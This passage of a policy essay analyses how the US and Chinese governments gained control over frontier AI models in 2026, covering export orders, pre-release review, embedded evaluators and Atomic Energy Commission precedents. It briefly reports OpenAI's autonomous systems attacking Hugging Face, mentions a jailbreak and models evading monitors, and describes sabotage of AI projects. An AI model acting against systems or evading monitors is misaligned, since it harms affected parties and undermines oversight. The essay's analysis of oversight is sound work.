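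The month before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a civilian office in the Commerce Department evaluate their unreleased models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But the order gave an intelligence agency the power to decide which models matter most. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that officials added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult only after the May draft.

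The order classifies the government's testing but not the model. A company may sell a model to millions of people while the test that qualified it for special treatment stays secret. The United States has no "born secret" rule for AI, and researchers can still publish their findings about it.

The rules for pre-release access are also hidden, though nobody has shown that they are formally classified. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

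### Who decides when a model comes out

The June 12 order came ten days after Trump ruled out licensing. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and the company's own employees. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, and Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

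The government had reportedly acted on a report from Amazon describing a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the report made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

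OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26, and said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on July 8.

Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of another export order makes every later request hard to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the technology industry, reached much the same view in June. An analysis at Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require licences without a statute.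 That may help explain why officials relied on a request and an existing export power.

"Licensing" describes the effect on these models well, but the process was less orderly than the word suggests. A licensing office has published criteria and someone to appeal to, whereas in The Cairo Review's account, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and the labs improvised a decision together. The state gained influence over release dates, but no single authority took over the decisions, so control was only partly centralized.

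The next large step was a safety accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Anthropic signed four days after it lost in the appeals court. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six had until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for their controls due a month later. The accord is closer to self-regulation than to security control, though Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

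Investors still own the frontier labs, pay for most of their work and choose their managers. In June Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the labs, and a draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization", but neither had changed the labs' ownership by early December. Anyone willing to pay could still use the main commercial models.

### How China steers its companies

China has more ways than the United States to direct its AI companies, so it has less reason to seize them. Officials can review a company's security, require it to register its models, allocate computing power, or speak to its managers through the Communist Party. An article in the Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and predicts that Beijing will keep the companies private for as long as steering works. A takeover could drive away engineers and slow the competition that made the companies useful. The article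 finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon openly uses American models.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that companies have already released as open source would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

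The Chinese draft restricts foreign access less than the American order of June 12, which barred foreigners from using two models. But the American order covered one company for 19 days, while China is writing a standing rule for a whole industry. Both governments have claimed a right to decide what AI foreigners can access.

### What caused the American controls

The controls have different causes, so one explanation can't cover them all. The table applies the five causal questions to each candidate.

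| Possible cause | Did control follow it? | Did officials name it? | Had the state sought such control earlier? | What do comparisons suggest? | Cause or pretext? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes, in June | Yes | Only reporting rules, in 2023 | Two companies with strong models both faced limits | Main cause of the June order |
| Military demand | Yes | Yes | The contract policy came before Anthropic's refusal | Other suppliers reached agreements | Main cause of the Pentagon's measures, with some signs of pretext |
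| Rivalry with China | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AI chips | Rivalry also delayed the order | Contributing cause, and sometimes a brake |
| Companies' security arguments | Yes, within months | Not in the order | Only reporting rules | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale | Probably affected the timing |
| Warnings of catastrophe | Yes, years later | No | No clear case | Trump dropped rules that followed such warnings | Background at most |
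| Mass protest | Only some of it came first | No | Yes, before protest was widespread | China steers its labs without it | No good evidence |

The Pentagon dispute began in January, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, and concerned what the military could do with a product it was already using. Hegseth demanded the same contract language from everyone. That demand came before any retaliation, though retaliation may have made the punishment harsher.

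The best explanation for the June order is that AI had become good at hacking. The order mostly covers protecting computer networks, finding software flaws and prosecuting people who use AI to break in. The Center for American Progress traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. Officials learned of the ability and the company's account of it at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two.

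If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the government withdrew Anthropic's model for something GPT-5.5 could also do, so the flaw Amazon reported can't be the full explanation. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were really punishing Anthropic over the military dispute. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to hold back GPT-5.6. The dispute might therefore explain why Anthropic got an order rather than a request, but not why officials tried to restrict both companies' models.

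Rivalry with China gave the US government a reason to guard American companies' AI models and also a reason not to slow those companies down. Trump's stated aims in June included "global AI dominance" and protection from theft, and fear of Chinese access reportedly contributed to the export order. But the White House had called off a May 21 signing ceremony for the order on government review of AI models because it might make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

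There is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe led to state control of AI. The strongest is from 2023, when President Biden used a defence production law to make developers report safety tests, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The timing suggests that the warnings may have influenced him. But Trump repealed Biden's order and has attacked people who say AI will destroy the world, so they are unlikely to have persuaded him. The June order also does not mention extinction or humans losing control of AI, which are the main fears of the people giving these warnings.

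The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards more control of AI, and public opposition isn't one of them. The four are a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. This is one analyst's forecast, so it is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the official texts. The June measures concerned hacking and foreign access, whereas measures prompted by protesters would probably have covered data centers or staff safety. When Trump signed the September accord, he also backed rapid data center construction despite local objections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

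Public opinion has influenced AI policy through ordinary politics. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits popular support for regulation with helping to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove it. He worries that an organized safety movement would make such support look manufactured and give officials an excuse to dismiss it. That outcome is arguably more likely than a military takeover of AI.

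### The charge against safety advocates

Protesters may have had little to do with the controls, but some critics blame a smaller and better-connected group. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who fear AI will push it into the military's hands. His argument has four steps:

1. Safety advocates spread the belief that superintelligent AI is possible and immensely powerful.
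2. This belief inspired entrepreneurs to found the leading AI labs.
3. Advocates are now trying to give the government the same belief.
4. A government that accepts it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century.

Landau-Taylor's claim that the AI safety movement helped AI labs get started is well supported. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by an institute founded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they helped to found OpenAI. A charity close to the movement gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic's founders cited safety when they left OpenAI to start a rival. Landau-Taylor says he warned two leading figures in the movement in 2013 that their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and both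 agreed that it might.

It is less clear how much advocates sped up AI development. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had ample commercial reasons to develop AI even if no one had warned about it. Still, advocates who helped start companies can't easily say that they only gave advice.

His claim about lobbying has less support, because the government that imposed the 2026 controls had rejected much of the movement's programme. A better argument is that the advocates' ideas contributed to security control by helping to produce the dangerous product, without having to persuade any officials. People who took the danger seriously founded Anthropic, and Anthropic built Mythos, which alarmed the government. This argument depends on whether another company would have built something similar a few months later, and GPT-5.6 suggests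 that one would have.

Governments do not always militarize powerful technologies. After biologists persuaded the government that recombinant DNA might be dangerous, it adopted civilian safety rules. Nixon gave up biological weapons, and officials eventually let companies export strong encryption. These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that governments look for military uses in anything powerful, but that doesn't mean they take over the research.

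Advocates can also reply that they asked for something else. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups Landau-Taylor names, and others, asked Trump to publish the secret framework and develop it openly. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. The physicists of 1945 asked for openness too. The advocates' replies show good faith, but they don't answer the charge, which is about what governments do with a warning, whatever the person giving it wanted.

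A stronger reply is that silence would not have hidden much, because an intelligence agency that does its own hacking can notice that a model is good at it. Anyone with access to Mythos could test its abilities, whereas Szilard had to explain to officials that a bomb was possible.

The prediction that safety-minded researchers would go to work for military labs also looks only partly right. Anthropic's engineers at the NSA fit it fairly well. But there is no public sign of a military lab building its own frontier model, and Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the safety movement, refused the Pentagon's terms.

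### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Leicht argues that predictions of a takeover of AI by the security services can bring one about, even if nobody convinces the government that AI is dangerous. Some of the influential people who make these predictions stand to gain, because a large lab with secret government contracts is hard for a newcomer to challenge, and a defence contractor can show investors a growing market. Others prepare for a takeover by recasting their own proposals as security policy. Money and attention follow, and people stop asking whether a takeover is a good idea.

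He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety advocate, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company had just won a defence contract. The paper is good evidence that some safety advocates did use military language. Britain had also just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the kind of repositioning he describes.

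The Cairo Review extends the argument to China, where officials may take American executives' comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons as a sign of what Washington intends. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison and points out that his chips also run video games and medical scanners. He wants to sell more of them to China, but he could still be right about how the comparison sounds in Beijing.

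The argument is weakest where it claims that talk led to government action. No official document from 2026 cites these predictions, though officials would be unlikely to record that an essay had influenced them. The labs' supposed motive also looks doubtful, since security control deprived Anthropic of its best products for 19 days and spoiled OpenAI's launch, and both companies objected. The predictions may have made intervention seem normal when Mythos appeared, but it is hard to believe that officials would have ignored Mythos without them.

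Leicht also listed reasons, in early 2025, to doubt that a takeover was coming. Some have aged badly.

| Leicht's observation in early 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon has only small, exploratory AI deals | Overtaken by the agreements with eight companies |
| The military is not adapting itself to AI | Overtaken by the June memorandum and the spread of Maven |
| Trump presents AI as a civilian achievement | Overtaken, though he still promotes its commercial value |
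| General AI models have little military value so far | Overtaken, at least for hacking |
| Washington has little appetite for costly intervention | Partly overtaken by the export order, but the government has not bought or seized a lab |
| Private money and competition drive AI development | Still true |
| China treats AI more like a commercial industry than a weapons programme | Mostly still true, with tighter steering |

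He had allowed that an external shock could outweigh all his reasons, and Mythos looks like one. Even so, the commercial barriers he described helped to delay and soften the June order.

His warning that security control is irreversible is too strong. The government lifted its order against Anthropic within weeks, and earlier governments eventually loosened their controls on satellites and encryption. But an order is easy to reverse when millions of customers want the product back. Control over models on classified networks is harder to reverse, because soldiers and intelligence officers come to depend on them and few outside customers will notice or complain.

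## Secrecy: who could still inspect, stop and correct AI work

Once a model runs only on a classified network, most of the people who might find a fault in it can no longer examine it. Whether that makes the model more dangerous depends on who still has access. Secrecy may help an inspector learn what a project does while making it harder for anyone else to judge the project, stop it or have errors corrected. These effects have to be compared with what outsiders could already do at private labs.

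### Outside evaluators at the labs

Most public knowledge about a frontier model comes from its system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish reports on new models, but the companies still run most of the tests themselves. They also invite some outsiders to test models before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests that included deception and hacking. Government testing is voluntary too, and according to Tech Jack Solutions, five labs have agreements with a civilian testing office.

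These tests show how a model behaves but not how the company trains or uses it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

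Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators read it and publish their conclusions.

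For METR's first large assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and how uncertain METR is about it, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

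SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check because its staff is small and has social ties to lab employees, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it has published at least one unwelcome finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but says they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. That counts against the charge that METR lacks independence, but Gyges's point about authority still holds because METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using those models.

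OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or controls. But Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who has not been pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

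OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Apollo won the right to describe publicly the limits on its access. By December, EconoTimes had reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that those limits might prevent a definite finding. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise, and both points seem right.

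### What a cleared inspector could do

Classification would change the position of inspectors and outsiders in different ways.

| | Evaluators at private labs, late 2026 | Government inspectors with clearances | Everyone else, if the work is classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | What the company agrees to show | Potentially everything | Official releases and leaks |
| Judge | Can publish conclusions, often without the evidence | Can share evidence, but only with other cleared people | Can judge only what has been released |
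| Stop | No power | Only if a law gives them power | Must persuade Congress or a court |
| Correct | Publicity and the company's goodwill | Superiors, inspectors general and congressional committees | Little chance until disclosure |

METR's redactions are a good argument for classified inspection. Anthropic feared that its rivals would read the evidence, but a second team of cleared experts could have checked METR's full reasoning without publishing anything. Confidentiality already helps reviewers in a smaller way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

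Some facts are also dangerous to publish. An inspector's account of how a company guards its model's weights could help a thief copy them and run the model without the company's safeguards. A detailed report on how a model evades its monitors could help someone build a more dangerous one. Governments can inspect such details while keeping them secret.

A government can also compel a company to cooperate, whereas Apollo had to negotiate, but that power comes from law, not secrecy. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can demand a bank's records and order changes. Their findings are confidential, but the rules they enforce are public. Bank supervisors sometimes fail too. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review with many of the confidential documents. Outsiders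 could then see what its supervisors had known and how slowly they had acted, whereas classified records may stay closed for decades.

### What secrecy costs

Classification shrinks the pool of people who can find mistakes. Foreign citizens generally can't get an American security clearance, and they make up a large part of the country's AI research workforce. A small cleared panel may do excellent work and still miss flaws outside the question it was given. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers study the secret algorithm in the Clipper chip and asked them whether it was strong. They correctly said it was. The next year Matt Blaze, who was free to choose what to test, found a flaw in the mechanism that gave police access, which the panel's report had not covered.

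Secrecy also makes whistleblowing harder. An employee with a security clearance can lawfully report a problem to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but may go to prison for telling a reporter. Officials can also revoke the employee's clearance, which usually ends the job, and judges have rarely examined the reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The official channels do protect secrets that an angry employee might wrongly think are safe to reveal.

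Private labs have also silenced staff. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days of press reports about it. A classified programme would be less likely to face such reports.

Courts defer to officials on secrets too. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold it, even from the judges, because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The victims' families obtained the declassified report almost half a century later and found that it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. Judges now inspect some disputed documents privately, but they still give great weight to an official's prediction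 that disclosure would cause harm.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's record

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the bomb programme, also had to promote and regulate commercial nuclear power. Officials soon declassified most information about power reactors but kept much of the weapons work secret, so the commission's history allows a rough comparison between largely open and largely secret work.

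Internal experts could find problems but not stop them. In 1956 the commission's reactor safety advisers reviewed the Fermi plant, an unusual reactor planned near Detroit. They reported that too little was known to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and granted a construction permit anyway, although one commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told Congress about the advisers' doubts.

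Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the advisers to publish their reports on proposed reactors. Trade unions sued to stop the plant, but in 1961 the Supreme Court deferred to the commission's judgment. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. Murray's disclosure and the 1957 requirement made later reviews more open, but neither they nor the lawsuit stopped this reactor.

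Open hearings achieved more in 1972–73, when critics questioned the commission's witnesses about whether emergency cooling would work in an accident. Several researchers from government laboratories testified that they had doubts too. The commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973. Outsiders could hardly have challenged the safety of a bomb plant this way, because they would not have seen the test results.

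A joint committee of Congress oversaw the secret work. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and its members saw documents that other members of Congress could not. Defenders of oversight by people with security clearances want this kind of arrangement, and the committee was unusually powerful. However, most of its members wanted more bombs and reactors, and the rest of Congress knew too little to challenge them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

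In the worst known failure, doctors working for the bomb programme injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how the body gets rid of it. With one possible exception, the patients did not know what they were receiving. In April 1947 an official ordered that documents on human experiments be kept secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

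Internal oversight did some good here too. The plutonium injections ended that year, and the commission's general manager told researchers to obtain patients' consent. A commission panel also reviewed the doses of radioactive isotopes that hospitals wanted to give people. But a federal advisory committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 found little evidence that the consent rule had reached most researchers.

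The experiments became public slowly. The commission quietly investigated the injections in 1974, and a House subcommittee published a report in 1986 that received little attention. In 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients, all of whom had died by then. Clinton's committee reported in 1995 and estimated that there had been several thousand government radiation experiments. Most used small doses unlikely to cause harm, but the committee found that officials had kept some secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

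Even openly published research can go uncorrected for decades. The US Public Health Service left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for forty years while its doctors published papers about them in medical journals. The study ended within months after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. The plutonium patients' families waited much longer for an explanation, partly because reporters could not read the files.

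Congress broke up the commission under a 1974 law, mainly because it thought one agency should not both promote and regulate an industry. In January 1975 an independent regulator took over the safety of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to an energy agency that continued to oversee its own safety. Congress did not create an independent board to check the plants' safety until 1988, thirteen years after civilian reactors got an independent regulator. The board's staff hold security clearances, and it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer publicly but may reject. The board shows that independent oversight of secret work is possible.

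### The classified tests of AI models

The AI model testing that began in 2026 repeats part of the commission's conflict of interest. The NSA's director decides which models need special treatment, and the agency reportedly uses one itself to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. This gives the agency expertise, but also an interest in what happens to the models it judges.

At a meeting in early August, the White House explained its unpublished rules for government review to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would receive the details. The list of "trusted partners" who would get early access was not public either, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that some in the industry expected companies outside the meeting to stay out of the voluntary process because they knew too little about it.

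Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It argues in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records' value "is measured in weeks", because models are already going through review. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed very little.

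The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could have a model early. One of the legal grounds for withholding the framework applies only to properly classified information, so the government is in effect asserting that its rules, as well as its tests, are classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on this.

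Officials have a reasonable case for withholding some of this. The Next Web notes that sophisticated adversaries can learn from a published framework what the government does and doesn't check. If the test questions leaked, developers could train a model to pass them. Hackers could use a list of partners to choose which companies to attack. None of these risks explains why the public can't know how a company appeals a decision or what legal authority the reviewers have.

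The government has been more open before. In late 2024 American and British government testers published joint reports on two new models, including how well the models could hack. Those models were much weaker, so the reports gave less away, but officials could still publish their methods and general findings and leave out the details.

Protect Democracy overstates its case in places. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the process has no legal authority "of any kind", although the group sued partly to find out what authority officials rely on. The secrecy also covers less than the commission's did. Once a company releases a model, independent researchers can test its hacking ability and may find that the government misjudged it. They can't do that before release, when a mistake is easiest to correct, or for a version that runs only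 on military networks.

### Whether national security lowers the standard

Inspectors with full access still need a standard to apply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that appeals to national security are lowering the standard for AI.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, thought experts in a democracy should calculate a technology's risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of daily life. Engineers can design to a limit like that. On one common scale, a safety system of the highest grade may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one of the lowest grade may fail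 up to once in ten.

No public body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West say AI companies and safety organizations have instead set vague goals, such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", and have cited the race with China and the risk of extinction to justify rapid military adoption. Khlaaf and West also criticize the Pentagon for assessing general capabilities instead of testing each system for a specific job. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Secrecy makes the problem worse because the company hides how it built the model and the military hides how the model is used.

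This last point is persuasive, and the eight companies' agreements to supply classified networks have made it more important since 2025. It is harder to establish that standards have fallen, since AI never had an agreed limit to lower. The paper's better evidence is that the Pentagon did not base its AI assessments on the safety standards it already had for other equipment. The military may have tested the models more strictly in secret, but outsiders can't check.

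Khlaaf and West also blame safety organizations too broadly, because many have asked for stricter tests and open rules. The pair's doubts that general models had much military value are much less convincing now that such models can break into computer networks. But a model can be very capable and still unreliable. That matters less in hacking, where an attacker can try again after a failure, than in targeting, where a soldier can't undo a strike on a wrongly identified target.

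They give broad democratic deliberation too much credit for the nuclear age's safety standards. For about twenty years, the commission that set many of those standards also promoted the industry and sometimes withheld its own experts' doubts. The United States adopted numerical safety goals for reactors only in 1986, after Congress had created a separate regulator and the public had been able to comment on drafts. This sequence supports their proposal to set limits for AI through open debate, but it also suggests that the debate may have to wait until no single agency both promotes and judges the technology.

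## One state programme or several companies: racing, safety and concentrated power

A single state AI programme would make one authority responsible for both building the technology and judging it, as the Atomic Energy Commission once was. That would be a problem even if the programme published everything it did. Whether to keep the work secret is a separate choice from whether to run it as one programme. NASA ran Apollo as a single programme in front of television cameras, while the companies on the Pentagon's classified networks compete with one another on secret work.

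Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single programme in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He says that letting a start-up develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028, and that it will centralize and militarize the work through soft nationalization. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could keep their owners and work for the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

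The case for such a programme has four premises:

1. With fewer projects racing one another, developers have more time for safety.
2. Only a state can protect the models from foreign spies.
3. An elected government has a better claim to command superintelligence than a company does.
4. One programme is easier to halt than several.

Aschenbrenner argues for the first three himself. He presents the project mainly as a forecast, and admits he isn't confident a government would run it competently. The forecast has not come true so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's May 2026 check of his predictions, found that the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, though the forecast's deadline had not passed. The American controls of June 2026 gave the state more authority over the labs but left them separate.

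### Fewer racers and a foreign rival

The research group Forethought examined the first premise in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can slow several companies at once. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies scrutinize each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

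Competition with China matters more than competition among the American companies. A country that pauses because its AI has become dangerous risks being overtaken unless it has a long lead. Pooling the American companies' chips might speed up development and lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for caution later. But China could respond by merging its own companies.

An invented example shows how much depends on that response. Two American labs are 24 and 25 months away from AI that can do AI research by itself, and a Chinese project is 30 months away. Whoever gets there first will pause to work on safety until the next rival catches up. If the American labs merge, they get there in 20 months.

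| | Leader ready | Next rival ready | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two American labs, no coordination | Month 24 | Month 25 | 1 month |
| Two American labs, and a law that makes both wait | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| One programme, China doesn't react | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 months |
| One programme, China speeds up by 5 months | Month 20 | Month 25 | 5 months |
| One programme, China speeds up by 9 months | Month 20 | Month 21 | 1 month |

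The leader moves on to more powerful AI when the next rival is ready. If China doesn't react, merging the two domestic labs delays that step from month 25 to month 30. If China speeds up by nine months, the step comes at month 21, four months sooner than if the labs had stayed apart, so the merger gains no time for safety. The merger gains more time than the law that makes both labs wait only if China speeds up by less than four months.

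The example favours the merger in two ways. It leaves out bureaucracy and lost innovation, which Forethought expects to slow a single project. It also assumes that the programme would use its ten months, but officials who had told voters that the country must beat China would find it hard to explain why their programme had paused. On the other hand, the law in the second row may never pass or may not work, and Forethought lists weak regulation among the ways its view could be wrong.

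It is unclear whether China is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American crash programme intended to beat China might prompt it to start racing.

### Whether a race is unavoidable

Supporters of a national project often say that the United States has no choice, since China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies by accepting their main assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. If its builders kept control, they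 could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. On that assumption, both countries should prefer that neither builds it.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the other state also holds back is greater than one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence, and large data centers are easy to see from space.

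The conclusion depends heavily on the value of being the only state to race. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A president whose engineers assure him that they can control superintelligence might well put the value that high. Katzke and Futerman recognize this problem and give the example of a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, so it goes ahead.

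Their argument is therefore best read as a reply to people who say a race is inevitable. It doesn't show that leaders will accept its account of the dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explain how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Theft and sabotage

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for a government project. He argues that leaving superintelligence to private labs would amount to handing it to China, because only a state can vet and monitor staff and guard data centers well enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, but warns that a national project would be hard to secure too. Soviet spies, for example, got into the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos despite the Army's secrecy.

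A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew very large, it might employ more people who could leak secrets than the separate companies did. Forethought doubts that a merger is necessary, because the government could supply or require strong protection at several companies.

Rivals can also try to wreck a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what might happen to an American desert compound built to achieve superintelligence. Satellites would spot it, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would act before the project succeeded. It could start by spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, then launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and finally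 fire missiles at the buildings. Putting the data center underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during the work.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that such threats will deter any bid for dominance. It calls this balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

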